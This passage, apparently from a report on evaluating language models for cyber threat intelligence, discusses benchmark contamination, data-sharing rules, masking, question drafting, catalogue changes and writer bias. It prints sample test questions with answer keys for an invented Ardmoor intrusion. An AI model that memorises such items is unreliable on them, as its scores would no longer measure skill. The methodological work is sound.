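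Security companies often report on the same attackers, which makes CTIConnect's questions about combining reports possible. An evaluator with a private report should therefore search public sources for its hashes, server addresses and program names before assuming its contents are secret. The search needs care, because entering an unpublished indicator into a public service can reveal it.

Developers can also train a model for a type of question without seeing the questions in a particular test. This is easy in threat intelligence because many answers are standard identifiers, which a program can check both in training and in testing.

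*Minerva* (Alam, Piplai and colleagues, 2026) shows how well this works. Three of the five researchers had worked on AthenaBench. The team collected 32,000 training examples for 16 tasks from ATT&CK, the CAPEC catalogue of attack patterns, the NVD and public collections of detection rules, then used them to train four small models. For each example, the model wrote eight answers, a program scored them against the known label, and training made the better answers more likely. When none of the eight was fully correct, the researchers usually showed the model the right label and asked for a short justification. If the justification passed several filters, they trained the model to produce it from the original question alone.

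The training raised the AthenaBench scores of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, from 17.4% to 48.4% for techniques, from 6.7% to 42.1% for mitigations and from 48.4% to 68.8% for weakness types. The new mitigation score is slightly above the 40.7% that GPT-5.4 got in the spring audit, although the two teams ran the test differently. On CyberSOCEval's questions about supplied reports, the same training changed the model's score by only a tenth of a point.

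Alam and colleagues tried to keep the training and test material separate. They trained on vulnerabilities from before 2025, while AthenaBench uses vulnerabilities from 2025, and they left multiple-choice questions out of the training set. They acknowledge that some overlap is hard to avoid because tests and training sets draw on the same public standards.

Their result on detection rules matters most to the owner of a private dataset. The researchers trained Llama on rules from Sigma, Microsoft Sentinel and Splunk but none from the security company Elastic. Llama's accuracy at labelling Elastic's rules with ATT&CK techniques still rose from 14.4% to 40.5%. Accuracy on a company's unpublished rules would probably rise by a similar amount. The improvement is real and useful if the company wants a model to label its rules, but an evaluator who treated the labelling score as a measure of general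 skill with threat intelligence would overrate the model.

### Safeguards and their limits

An evaluator can limit the dataset to events that happened after a model's training data end, as AthenaBench did for the models of 2025. Training data that end in June 2026 can't include an intrusion from that September. They may still describe the program that Quiet Heron used in 2025, and a model that can search the web during the test may find articles about the intrusion. Cutoff dates differ between models, so every event in a comparison has to be newer than the latest cutoff.

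Some evaluators compare a model's scores on material from before and after its training cutoff, and take a drop as a sign of memorisation. But scores also change with the date of the material for other reasons. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, tested two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on dated material. Both versions did worse on newer items in a task about scientific citations and better on newer items in a task about news. The news articles all date from 2020 or earlier, long before the models' training ended, so the cutoff can't explain that trend. A drop after the cutoff may mean only that the newer questions are harder, while easier new questions could hide memorisation. Running an older model with an earlier cutoff on the same questions helps to distinguish memorisation from a change in difficulty. If both models' scores drop at the same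 date, the questions probably changed.

Regularly rebuilding the dataset from fresh material reduces contamination and makes the score a better guide to performance on future work. Thomas and colleagues tested 19 open models on 12 dated datasets, including about 117,000 severity ratings and 132,000 weakness labels from the NVD. Predicting the next year's score from the latest year's alone, rather than from the average of all earlier years, reduced the average error by about a third. Methods that accounted for dates also roughly halved how often a buyer would pick a model more than two points worse than the best available. An evaluator should therefore record the date of every item and report recent items separately.

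However, a rebuilt dataset is a different test. If a model scores 68% on this year's edition and its predecessor scored 72% on last year's, the new edition may just be harder. To compare the models, the evaluator has to run both on the new edition. Each edition also needs new human checking, which is manageable for vulnerability records but takes a lot of work for questions about long reports.

Another option is to publish part of the dataset and hold back the rest, as the security company GreyNoise does with variants of recorded attacks. Outsiders can then inspect the style and quality of the questions, and the evaluator can look for models that do much better on the published part. This comparison is fair only if the evaluator splits the dataset at random. Questions about the same incident should also stay together, because a published question may reveal the answer to a hidden one.

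The two parts must also stay separate, as *Minerva* illustrates. The researchers saved several versions of each model during training and chose which to report partly by their scores on AthenaBench's short public edition. The full tests used for the final results include 900 of that edition's questions. The researchers disclose the overlap and provide a separate analysis without those questions. Choosing a version this way is a much less serious problem than training on the answers, but it favours whichever version happens to do well on those 900 questions.

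Having an independent third party hold the questions addresses both secrecy and the owner's interests. The third party runs each model under the same settings and releases only the scores. But testing a closed model through its developer's own service still gives the developer the questions. *TRUCE* proposes systems that hide the questions from the model's owner and let the owner keep the model's weights (the numbers that define it) private. It reports experiments showing that this is practical. The third party also needs security experts who can find mistakes in the answer key, and an income that doesn't depend on the developers it ranks.

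### A closed-book check worked through

None of these measures shows how much a model already knows about a particular set of reports. A closed-book check gives some evidence. Suppose an evaluator writes 200 four-option questions about 40 private reports, and a model answers 140 correctly (70%) with the reports and 90 (45%) without them.

The 25-point gap shows that the reports helped. If the questions were independent, chance could shift the gap by about seven points either way. The uncertainty is larger than that because each report supplies several questions, but chance almost certainly doesn't explain the whole gap.

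Guessing alone would get 25%, so a score of 45% doesn't mean that the model remembers 45% of the answers. If the model knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses the rest, then *k* + 0.25(1 − *k*) = 0.45, which makes *k* about 27%. Only some of that 27%, and possibly none of it, would be contamination, because a model can know an answer without remembering the attack. If asked which of two network locations belonged to an innocent business, it might pick florist.example over 203.0.113.45 because the name sounds like a shop. It might also know that intruders often disable detection agents, or notice that three of the options are silly.

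The gap also doesn't measure how many answers the model got by reading. For that, the evaluator has to compare the two runs question by question. The results might look like this:

| | Right without the report | Wrong without the report | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right with the report | 80 | 60 | 140 |
| Wrong with the report | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| Total | 90 | 110 | 200 |

The report turned 60 wrong answers into right ones and 10 right answers into wrong ones, for a net gain of 50. The same two scores would also fit tables with anywhere from 50 to 110 questions in the top middle cell. For the 80 questions that the model got right both times, these runs don't show whether it used the report. It may have read the report carefully and reached an answer that it could also have guessed.

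With a report, the model correctly answered 60 (55%) of the 110 questions it had missed without one. That 55% is a stricter measure of reading than the original 70%, and worth reporting alongside it. But comparing this model with a rival on those 110 questions alone would be unfair, since the evaluator chose questions that this model had missed. It is fairer to remove the questions that a separate group of models can answer without the reports, then test both candidates on the rest.

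Even a closed-book score of 25% wouldn't prove that the model had never seen the material. The model may recall a public account of the same attack only when given a detail from the report, and it could then supply a fact that the report leaves out.

Two further runs would make the result easier to interpret. In the first, the evaluator removes the options and asks for a written answer. If the closed-book score falls from 45% to 5%, guessing and elimination probably explain most of the original score. In the second, the evaluator changes a fact in the report, for example by writing that Ardmoor's intruder used a stolen password instead of a flaw in the server, and updates the answer key to match. If the model still names the flaw, it isn't relying on the report.

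### What the Traffic Light Protocol allows

A source's restrictions on sharing may determine which data an evaluator can use. The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), an international association, maintains the Traffic Light Protocol. *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)*, a page by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, lists version 2.0, from August 2022, as current. The table compares the sharing limits in FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)* with the rules that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA (2026), adopted for its own staff and contractors in April 2026.

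| Label | Who may receive the information, under FIRST's text | ENISA's rule for outside AI tools |
|---|---|---|
| RED | The individual recipients only | Prohibited |
| AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know | Prohibited |
| AMBER | The same people, and the organisation's clients who need to know | Prohibited |
| GREEN | The recipient's community, but not through public channels | Not among the prohibited labels |
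| CLEAR | Anyone, subject to copyright | Allowed, subject to copyright |

ENISA lets staff process sensitive information only with models that the European Commission runs internally. Its list of prohibited labels omits GREEN, but under a separate rule on intellectual property, staff should avoid material that is neither their own nor in the public domain. CERT-EU's *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2025), guidance from the EU institutions' incident response service, is simpler and stricter, and advises the institutions to put only CLEAR information into commercial models.

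FIRST's text doesn't mention AI, and it leaves the use of labels in automated exchanges to whoever designs the exchange. But its definition of a client suggests that AMBER does not allow an evaluator to send a report to a model provider. Clients are people or organisations that receive security services from the recipient, whereas a model provider supplies a service to the recipient.

Some groups have looser rules. *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) Designations*, from FS-ISAC, an intelligence-sharing body for financial firms, lets members pass AMBER information to service providers that have a contractual duty to keep it confidential, but only to reduce risks to the member's organisation. Investigating a live attack with a model would fit that purpose more clearly than comparing five models.

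The White House's *Federal Government Use of TLP* (2024) notes that the protocol is not legally binding, although a contract may impose similar duties. Organisations follow it largely because a source that can't trust them may stop sharing. Sharing more widely than a label permits requires the source's explicit permission. An evaluator should ask for it before writing the questions, and tell the source which providers will receive the material and how long they will keep it. The label applies to the information itself, so rewriting an AMBER report as multiple-choice questions doesn't remove the restriction.

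### Sending questions to a provider, or keeping them in-house

When an evaluator tests a model on its developer's servers, the developer receives every question, the accompanying report or logs, and all the answer options. The answer key stays private if the evaluator marks the answers locally. If the evaluator uses another company's model to mark them, that company receives the key as well. Even a question as short as why the detection agent on Ardmoor's file-transfer server stopped reporting discloses that Ardmoor had an intrusion and that its protection failed.

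According to CERT-EU, in July 2025 OpenAI kept API requests for 30 days and did not train on them, but reserved the right to use ChatGPT conversations. CERT-EU also warned that outsiders had no guaranteed proof of compliance. Terms change, so an evaluator needs to read the current ones and record which questions went to which provider. Once ten developers have received a private dataset, it is no longer private as far as contamination is concerned, even if all ten keep their promises.

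One alternative is a contract under which the provider stores the data in a particular region and doesn't train on them. CERT-EU gives the example of Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which the European Commission approved for sensitive but unclassified information. The evaluator can also download a model and run it on its own machines. This keeps the questions in-house but requires expensive processors and skilled staff, and it works only for models whose developers release the weights. OpenAI and Anthropic don't release the weights of their leading models, so a comparison that includes them can't be run entirely on local machines.

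Evaluators can also mask sensitive details before sending any data. *CyberMaskQA* (Gaddi, Noh and colleagues, 2026) introduces a dataset for studying this, with 250 multiple-choice questions about invented but realistic organisations. In one, a user called k_patel asks to reach an internal website from a personal phone, and the model must check a log and an access policy before deciding whether to allow it. The masked version replaces "k_patel" with a label for user accounts. Eleven other labels cover details such as addresses, file paths, machine names, locations and dates.

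Masking was unreliable. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the first round, and human reviewers found 115 failures in the 250 entries. Many shared an origin, because Gaddi and colleagues generated several variations from each base question, and a name missed in the base question could carry over into all of them. An evaluator who writes several questions about one incident could easily repeat a mistake the same way.

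The researchers also tested four small models that an organisation could run locally to mask sensitive details before sending data out. The most thorough, Ministral 3 8B, caught 92.5% of these details on average. The dataset contains 2,141 of them, so roughly 160 would get through at that rate. Only 61.7% of what it masked was sensitive, so it also removed harmless text that another model might need to answer the question. Addresses and file paths have recognisable formats, so they were easier to mask than incident numbers and device names, for which the researchers suggest using fixed rules.

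Gaddi and colleagues also report that the models best at answering questions were worse at masking. Llama 3.1 8B had the highest accuracy, at 78.0%, and the worst masking, while Ministral got only 40.8% of the questions right. This is weak evidence for a general trade-off, since there were only four models and Ministral lost marks for adding explanations to answers that were supposed to be a single letter. Even if the trade-off exists, an organisation can use one model for masking and test a different one.

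Masking can also make a question unanswerable. If the same label replaces both 203.0.113.45 and the address of Ardmoor's own server, nobody can work out which machine contacted which. Numbered labels keep the machines distinct, and moving every date by the same number of days preserves the order of events. Even then, a reader who knows the industry might recognise Ardmoor from the date of its outage and the phrase "logistics company". Someone who knows the incident should therefore read every masked item before it leaves the organisation. The organisation should also test a local model on both versions to check that masking hasn't removed the evidence.

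Artificial logs avoid the disclosure problem. *Choose your fighter* (Bianco, 2026) describes how Cisco's Talos security team used its open-source generator, EvidenceForge, to produce 80,054 log records covering six hours at an imaginary company. Talos then gave the same records to 66 combinations of Anthropic and OpenAI models and reasoning settings, and compared how well they judged whether the logs were real or synthetic. This task assumes that artificial logs contain signs that give them away. In an ordinary investigation exercise, a model might use such signs as a shortcut to the planted attack. Artificial logs are therefore more suitable for shortlisting closed models than for deciding whether to trust one with real incidents. For that decision, the organisation can test the shortlisted models on its own records, under a contract that its sources accept.

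## Turning threat reports into questions with answer keys

Once evaluators have reports they are allowed to use, they need questions whose answers they can defend. They usually choose the reports, extract the text and images, draft questions, validate the drafts, have experts review them and freeze a version. Language models now write most of the drafts, so most of the effort goes into checking them.

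### Choosing and extracting the reports

For CyberSOCEval, Deason and colleagues took reports from CrowdStrike, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the National Security Agency and the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center. They chose reports with at least medium technical depth that together covered a range of attackers, techniques and report types, from accounts of long campaigns to advisories about vulnerabilities.

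An organisation building a test for its own use should also choose reports by sector. Ardmoor would want reports about attacks on freight companies and file-transfer servers, and would have little use for ones about cash machines. The organisation should limit how many reports concern any one group. If a third of the attribution questions are about the same attackers, a model can get a third of them right by giving that name every time.

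A report can have too little technical detail to support a question, or so much that it gives away the answer. A news summary might say only that hackers "got past security software" at Ardmoor, which is too vague for a question about techniques. Many government advisories end with a table of the ATT&CK techniques the attacker used. The evaluator can use the table as an answer key but has to delete it from the copy given to the model.

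A recent date on a source doesn't guarantee that its content is new. For AthenaBench's technique and mitigation questions, Alam and colleagues used ATT&CK entries that MITRE had created or modified between January 2024 and July 2025. A modified entry may be years old with only one recent correction, and a newly created entry can describe old behaviour. MITRE dates its entry for T1685, the technique of disabling security tools, to 14 April 2026, but the examples in it include a 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid. A filter for entries created since April 2026 would include T1685, although text about the behaviour under another label has been available for training models for years. For reports, the date of the attack is a better guide to whether the material is new than the date of the page.

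Extracting the text from reports is mostly routine. The AthenaBench team used standard software to pull it from web pages, and Deason and colleagues saved each PDF page as an image and also extracted the text. An evaluator should compare a few extracted reports with the originals, because tables often come out scrambled. Report writers tend to alter dangerous addresses, for example by writing 203.0.113[.]45, so that nobody clicks on them by accident. The answer key has to treat the altered and ordinary forms as the same address.

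### Drafting the questions

Alam and colleagues used GPT-5 to write AthenaBench's knowledge questions from sources including ATT&CK, CWE, CISA advisories and the EU's data protection law. They asked for five options per question, one right answer, an explanation, and a mix of plain recall and practical judgement. They generated more questions from longer documents, for a total of 3,879. This is convenient, but it gives long documents more weight in the score whether or not they matter more to an analyst. A maximum number of questions per document would limit this.

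Nobody had to write questions for the vulnerability tasks, because the NVD supplies both the description and the label. The researchers' program downloaded records published from January to July 2025 and kept only the latest of any with identical descriptions. It dropped records with descriptions shorter than 25 words for the weakness task and 30 words for the severity task. For the weakness task, it also kept only records with exactly one CWE label.

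The single-label rule gives every question one expected answer, but it excludes flaws for which the NVD lists several weaknesses, and these may be the harder ones. Even when the NVD lists one label, it may not be the only reasonable one. Removing identical descriptions also leaves near-duplicates in place. AthenaBench's published example concerns a WordPress plugin, and many other records repeat its wording, changing only the plugin's name, version and faulty function. A model that recognises the wording will get all of these right, so 2,000 records amount to fewer than 2,000 independent questions.

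For the questions on techniques and mitigations, Alam and colleagues started from the answer. Their program picked a technique from ATT&CK's machine-readable file, looked up the mitigations MITRE links to it, and had GPT-5 turn the technique's description into a short attack scenario. Because the answer key comes from MITRE, GPT-5 can't introduce errors into it, but it can write a scenario that fits another technique equally well. The team describes human checks on the knowledge and attribution questions, but none on these scenarios.

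Deason and colleagues used two methods to turn reports into questions for CyberSOCEval. The first starts from a list of categories, such as the phases of the Cyber Kill Chain, a model that divides an attack into stages from reconnaissance to the attacker's final goal. A Llama model expands the list to suit the report and writes a question for each category. Its instructions require questions that take several steps of reasoning and whose answers do not appear directly in the report. For Ardmoor, the category "command and control" might produce a question about which trace suggests that the intruder's program was still waiting for commands.

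In the second method, the model reads the report page by page and records relationships as chains, such as "program → downloaded from → florist.example" and "program → contacted → 203.0.113.45". It then writes questions that require following at least three links and applying security knowledge. For Ardmoor, one question might be what the intruder could still do if the company blocked only 203.0.113.45. The answer, which requires facts from several parts of the report, is that the intruder could break in again through the unrepaired flaw and download another copy of the program from florist.example.

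Categories give even coverage and make gaps easy to see, but relationships are better for producing questions that connect facts. In *CyberPal.AI*, Levi, Alluouche and colleagues (2024) found when creating training examples that models given a whole document tend to focus on isolated passages and miss the relationships between its parts. They don't measure how often this happens. For material from MITRE's catalogues, they avoided the problem by using templates instead of a language model. They filled in the templates from the links between entries, such as those from a malicious program to a technique and from the technique to a tactic. An evaluator could write test questions in the same way, and the answers would be as reliable as the catalogue.

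The relationship method's automatic check is weak because it compares each question with the extracted chains instead of the report. If the model wrongly recorded that the intruder rented florist.example, a question built on that mistake would pass. The category method's check is meant to use the report. Deason and colleagues don't give separate scores for the two kinds of question, so readers can't tell from the results which method works better.

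### Validating, reviewing and freezing

Alam and colleagues had GPT-5 and Gemini Pro answer all 3,879 draft knowledge questions for AthenaBench. Human reviewers then checked each question where either model's answer differed from the key. They removed 279 questions as ambiguous or lacking context, and corrected the options or wording of another 126. The team sampled the final 3,000 questions from the remaining 3,600.

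The reviewers kept a flagged question if they found nothing wrong with it. Deleting every flagged question would have left only questions that both models could answer, and both would have scored close to 100%.

However, the procedure misses questions where both models agreed with a wrong key, because no human looked at them. The reviewers removed or corrected about 10% of the drafts, but nobody knows how many faulty ones went unflagged. An evaluator can estimate this number by having experts check a random sample of unflagged questions. If they find four bad ones in 200, a set of 3,000 unflagged questions probably contains about 60. Finding none in 200 would still be consistent with an error rate of up to about 1.5%.

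The check also favours the models that do the flagging, because it catches faulty questions on which GPT-5 or Gemini loses marks but misses those on which only other models do. Flagging with models that aren't being compared would avoid this.

Checking every question by hand doesn't solve the problem either. For CTIBench, Alam and colleagues checked about 3,000 questions that GPT-4o had written and kept 2,500. They often found that several options were right or that GPT-4o's answer was wrong, but the faulty question about allowlists was still among those they kept. The reviewers could see the source pages, and someone who reads the source beside the answer may notice that the words match but miss that the question makes no sense by itself. It is safer for an expert to answer each question before seeing the key, and then compare the two.

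The expert review of CyberSOCEval mattered more because the automatic check on category questions may not have worked. In the code that Deason and colleagues print, the program prepares a request to the checking model but sends an earlier request instead. The team may have run a different version of the code.

Questions with several right answers are harder to review because the expert has to judge every option correctly for the answer key to be right. Of CyberSOCEval's 588 questions, 387 have more than one right answer. If an expert judges each option correctly 98% of the time and the errors are independent, the key for a six-option question will be right only about 89% of the time.

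The last step is to freeze a version of the dataset. The evaluator saves the questions, the answer key and the sources as they stood that day. The saved version also includes the drafting prompts, the name of the model that wrote the drafts, the reviewers' decisions and the versions of ATT&CK and CVSS. For NVD records, the evaluator notes both the publication date and the download date, because a label may have changed in between. Any later correction gets a new version number, and old scores stay attached to the old version.

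AthenaBench's short public edition is a fair substitute for the full test only when the evaluator needs an overall score. To choose it, Alam and colleagues drew ten random subsets and kept the one whose overall results were closest to the full test's. Each of the twelve models' combined scores differs by at most 1.5 points between the two editions, but scores on single tasks can differ much more. For example, Llama 3.3 70B answered 30.4% of the technique questions correctly on the full test and 44.0% on the short one.

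### Four questions from the Ardmoor report

The Ardmoor report can supply a question of each main type. In the table, "parent identifier" means a technique's number without the digits that mark a sub-technique.

| Type | Material the model receives | Question | Answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | None | In version 20 of ATT&CK for enterprise systems, which tactic covers disabling a security tool: Defense Evasion, Stealth, Defense Impairment or Execution? | Defense Impairment |
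| Technique mapping | One sentence about the action at 02:25 | Which technique in version 20 best describes this action? Give one parent identifier. | T1685 |
| Severity | A description of the flaw in the file-transfer server | What are the eight CVSS 3.1 judgements? | The worst value for each except spread, giving 9.8 |
| Attribution | The report without the group's name, and profiles of four groups | Which group does the evidence fit best, and how strong is the evidence? | Quiet Heron, with moderate confidence, because of the shared code and the choice of victims |

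The recall question mentions nothing specific to Ardmoor because an unpublished intrusion can't be in a model's training data. One wrong option is Defense Evasion, the tactic that MITRE retired in April 2026, and a model that chooses it probably has outdated knowledge. A model that chooses Stealth, another wrong option, may have current knowledge but confuse hiding from a security tool with breaking it.

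The incident report leaves out a fact the model needs to answer the severity question. The report says that anyone on the internet can run commands on the server, but not what those commands are allowed to do. If the server software runs under a restricted account, an expert might rate the damage as low. The evaluator should add that the commands run with full administrator rights, if that is true.

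AthenaBench's published severity example has a similar gap. It describes a flaw in AutoGPT, a program for running AI agents, that an attacker exploits by proposing a change to the project's code on the website GitHub. The answer key lists the privileges required as none and the score as 9.8, without noting that the privilege rating is arguable. Proposing a change requires a GitHub account. An expert who counts an ordinary account as a low level of privilege would score the flaw 8.8, while another might disagree because anyone can open an account for free.

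The model needs the profiles to answer the attribution question because it can't know about an invented group. In a real test, the profiles also reduce the advantage of having memorised a famous group. At least one other profile should describe a group that attacks freight companies, so that the model can't identify the attacker from the victim's industry alone. The full set should also include cases where the evidence doesn't distinguish between the groups and the right answer is to say so. Otherwise, a model that always names a group will score better than it should.

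The technique question is easy to write badly. A first draft might be:

> The intruder impaired Ardmoor's defences by stopping the detection agent, then downloaded a program from florist.example. Which ATT&CK technique did the intruder use? (a) T1190 (b) T1562 (c) T1685 (d) T1105

This draft describes two actions, so T1685 and T1105, the technique of bringing tools into a victim's network, are both right. T1562 was also right until April 2026, and the question doesn't specify a version. The wording makes this worse. T1562 was called Impair Defenses, so the phrase "impaired Ardmoor's defences" points the model towards the outdated answer. A better version is:

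> At 02:25 the intruder stopped the server's endpoint detection agent. Which technique in version 20 of ATT&CK for enterprise systems best describes this action? Give one parent technique ID.

The answer is T1685. Without the options, a model can't reach it by elimination. The evaluator should record T1562 separately from other wrong answers, because a model that gives it has recognised the behaviour but used an outdated catalogue. To test recognition alone, the evaluator can give every model the current list of techniques with the question.

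### Clues and names in attribution questions

A report can still reveal which group it describes after the group's name is removed. For AthenaBench's attribution questions, Alam and colleagues had GPT-5 reduce each report to a list of facts, call the group "they" and leave out any sentence that named another group. Human reviewers then looked for remaining clues. The paper's example is a report on APT28 that still mentions "the Russian GRU hacking group" (the GRU is Russia's military intelligence agency).

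The published APT41 question shows how many identifying details can remain after such a review. It names three malicious programs and lists exact web addresses that the attackers used, any of which could lead a model with web search to the original article. It also includes a note that more indicators are available from Google Threat Intelligence, although the instructions to GPT-5 ruled out references to the source. The note suggests who published the report, and therefore which groups it is likely to cover.

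An evaluator can test whether certain details give away the answer by showing a model only those details. If the model names APT41 from the three program names alone, it doesn't need the rest of the question. Deleting every distinctive detail would remove too much, because analysts rely on malware and infrastructure when they attribute attacks. One solution is to replace each program's name with a description of what it does and supply separate evidence about which groups have used similar programs.

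Groups also have several names. For CTIBench, Alam and colleagues checked each answer by hand for aliases, but names listed as aliases may not mean the same thing. Security companies define groups from the attacks they have seen, so one company's group may cover only part of another's. For example, MITRE lists APT38 and Lazarus Group separately, while some researchers use "Lazarus" for all hacking by the North Korean state. If the answer key is APT38, "Lazarus" may be an alias, a less precise answer or a mistake, depending on whose definitions apply. The evaluator should choose one organisation's definitions, name it in the question and note where other companies define the group differently.

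Sometimes organisations disagree about who carried out an attack. Even when two companies publish the same attribution, the second may have relied on the first's report, so their agreement isn't always independent support. If the evidence is thin, the evaluator can test reading comprehension by asking the model which group a particular company blamed and why. The evaluator should ask who carried out the attack only when the attribution has held up, and the answer key should record who made the attribution, when and with what confidence.

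CTIBench's looser score, which also credits plausible answers, is fairer to the model but only a partial solution. If a report lacks the evidence to identify the group, an expert shouldn't be able to name it either, so "The report does not contain enough evidence" would be a better answer key than the group's name.

### When experts disagree about techniques

Deason and colleagues originally planned a task in which models would extract the people, programs and other items in a report and map how they relate. They dropped it because they couldn't settle on a standard set of categories, and because deciding how a report's information fitted the categories proved subjective. They add that security has no universally accepted framework for describing such relationships beyond ATT&CK.

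ATT&CK doesn't remove the disagreement. Two experts listing every technique in the Ardmoor report could both read it correctly and still produce different lists. One might include only what the intruder did on Ardmoor's server, while the other adds the earlier renting of 203.0.113.45 and hijacking of florist.example, because ATT&CK has techniques for acquiring and compromising infrastructure. They may also differ over the program's contact with 203.0.113.45 every ten minutes. One might assign the technique for communicating over web protocols, while the other assigns nothing because the report doesn't say which protocol the program used.

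Clearer instructions can resolve many of these differences. The evaluator might tell both experts to include preparation but label only what the text states. If they still disagree, a third expert can decide, or the key can accept both answers. The evaluator should keep the original labels as well as the final decision. If two experts agreed on 80 of 100 passages before discussing them, a model that matches 85 of the final labels isn't clearly worse than an expert.

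Asking for a single technique makes agreement easier but can hide a real dispute. In AthenaBench's example with the answer T1562, the attacker stops the endpoint protection, changes its configuration, excludes a folder from scanning and suppresses event recording. In 2025 an expert could have classified these actions under different sub-techniques, so using the parent identifier as the answer avoided having to choose between them. However, this created a new problem when MITRE reorganised the catalogue.

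### When ATT&CK changes

According to Elastic, version 19 merged T1562 and two of its sub-techniques, T1562.001 and T1562.006, into T1685. MITRE's description of T1685 includes stopping security services and modifying their configuration files, and its detection advice mentions altered registry keys and exclusion lists. All four actions in AthenaBench's example fit T1685, so that is now the correct answer.

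Replacing T1562 with T1685 throughout AthenaBench would be a mistake, because MITRE gave the other T1562 sub-techniques their own new identifiers. In version 19, for instance, tampering with the Windows firewall is T1686.003. A 2025 question about an intruder switching off that firewall would have had T1562 as its key, but the correct parent identifier is now T1686. AthenaBench's keys omit the sub-technique, so an evaluator has to go back to the scenario to tell which replacement is right. A dataset that asks for parent identifiers should therefore still store the full identifier for each answer.

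MITRE retires an entry either by revoking it, which means another entry replaces it, or by deprecating it, which means it has no replacement. MITRE also publishes a machine-readable list of changes with each release, so a program can find every affected answer key and a person can then decide what the new answer should be. Deprecated entries can come back. The October 2026 release restored a mobile technique that, according to MITRE, had last appeared in version 11.

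Answer keys for mitigation questions can change too. MITRE now lists seven defensive measures for T1685. If AthenaBench used this technique in its mitigation task, the evaluator would have to replace the whole list of expected measures. A program that checked only for retired technique identifiers would miss any change to the measures.

MITRE's *Version History* shows a major release roughly every six months and keeps old versions online, so an evaluator can tie each question to a version. A question that asks for the answer "in version 18" will always have the same right answer, which is useful for repeating an old experiment. This is less useful for a security team, which has to label new incidents with the current catalogue.

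### When the vulnerability database changes

Changes at the NVD are harder to notice because the record may look the same. On 15 April 2026, NIST (2026) announced that it would no longer try to analyse every new vulnerability. Submissions had risen 263% between 2020 and 2025, and although NIST analysed nearly 42,000 vulnerabilities in 2025, it couldn't keep up. It now prioritises those that could do the most widespread damage and lists the rest without scheduling analysis. It said it would also leave its entire backlog from before March 2026 unscheduled.

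NIST also stopped routinely adding its own severity score when the organisation that submitted the vulnerability, often the software's maker, has already provided one. Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* reports an exception for scores that NIST staff think don't fit the vulnerability.

Bos (2026), in *Two Months In*, counted 13,441 vulnerabilities published in the two months after the announcement. NIST had analysed about half of them (6,759) and had given only about 20% (2,645) a severity rating of its own. The company that published the count sells a service to fill in the missing data, so it benefits if the gap looks large, but the figures fit the policy NIST announced.

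This affects AthenaBench. When a record has severity ratings from both NIST and the submitter, Alam and colleagues' program uses NIST's, and otherwise it uses the submitter's. If someone ran it on records from May 2026, most of the severity keys would come from submitters. A change in a model's score between the 2025 and 2026 editions might then reflect the change in who rated the records. Using only records that NIST rated wouldn't fix this, because under the new policy those records are an unusual sample that includes vulnerabilities whose submitters gave no rating and some whose rating NIST disputed.

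NIST used to reanalyse every record that changed after its first analysis, but now does so only if it learns of a change that materially affects its labels. A vendor might revise a description to say that an attacker needs to log in first, and if NIST doesn't hear of the revision, the old severity rating could stay in place. A model that rated the severity correctly from the new description would then be marked wrong.

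An evaluator who builds a test from NVD records should store the source of each label and report scores separately for each source. Having two experts label a small sample would show whether submitters and NIST differ much. AthenaBench's 2025 edition can still serve as a fixed test, but its answers follow the old labelling policy, and a team that now receives mostly submitters' labels may want its models to match a different standard.

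### When the question writer takes the test

GPT-5 helped write four of AthenaBench's six tasks and was then tested on all six. Alam and colleagues acknowledge that this may give it a modest advantage. Deason and colleagues give the same warning about Llama models and CyberSOCEval. They used only Llama to write questions because other companies' terms of use restrict what customers may do with their models' output. Many other evaluators will face the same restrictions.

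A model could have an advantage on a test it wrote. It may find its own phrasing easier to understand. It probably writes about facts it can already recall and omits facts in the source that it didn't identify as important. If it also writes the answer key, it is likely to repeat its mistakes on the test and have them marked correct. This risk is greatest for AthenaBench's knowledge questions. For the technique and mitigation questions, GPT-5 wrote only the scenarios, and for the attribution questions, the answers came from the original reports.

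The published scores give a rough idea of how large the effect might be. On the two vulnerability tasks, which GPT-5 did not help write, it scored about the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 71.6% against 71.2% for weakness types and 85.4% each for severity. On the tasks it did help write, GPT-5 led Gemini by 2.9 points on knowledge, 4.2 on mitigations and 8 on attribution, but trailed by 0.2 on techniques. This is roughly the pattern we would expect if helping to write the questions gave GPT-5 an advantage, or if it were simply better at those tasks. With 100 attribution questions, the 8-point gap could also easily be chance.

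CTIBench gives less reason for concern. GPT-4o wrote most of its knowledge questions, and GPT-4, from the same developer, beat Gemini 1.5 on them by 5.6 points. But GPT-4 had a similar lead, 5.4 points, on weakness types, where Alam and colleagues took the questions and answers from the NVD. Later results on AthenaBench point the same way. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on all six tasks in 2026, so any advantage OpenAI's models had there was too small to put GPT-5.4 ahead.

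An evaluator can measure the effect by having two models write questions from the same reports under the same instructions, and then testing both on both sets. The results might look like this:

| | Questions written by model A | Questions written by model B |
|---|---|---|
| Model A's score | 80% | 74% |
| Model B's score | 76% | 78% |

Both models average 77%, but each leads by four points on the questions it wrote. A buyer who had used only model A's questions would have concluded that A was better. Model A's score relative to model B's changes by eight points between the two sets, so each set favours its writer by about four. Chance alone would seldom produce a change that large with 500 questions in each set, but it easily could with 100.

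The simplest protection is to draft the questions with a model that isn't being tested, preferably one from a different company, since models from the same developer may share training data and habits of phrasing. If every model that writes good questions is also being tested, the evaluator can divide the drafting equally among them and report scores separately for each model's questions. Human experts should still decide the answers. They can correct a wrong answer key, but they can't easily notice what a model's questions leave out, so they should also write some questions directly from the reports.

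## Building tests from recorded attacks and analysts' work

Much of an analyst's work has no single written answer. Analysts search logs, write rules for detecting attacks, decide which reports deserve attention and explain what happened. An evaluator can test some of this work by using the model's output. For example, the evaluator can run a detection rule the model wrote on recorded attacks and count how many it catches.

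### One problem from the GreyNoise index

GreyNoise's *AI Cyber Index*, launched on 12 November 2026, tests 46 models on 145 problems in this way. GreyNoise is a security company whose sensors draw attackers onto infrastructure it controls. It labels the traffic, files and commands it records and sells the resulting intelligence.

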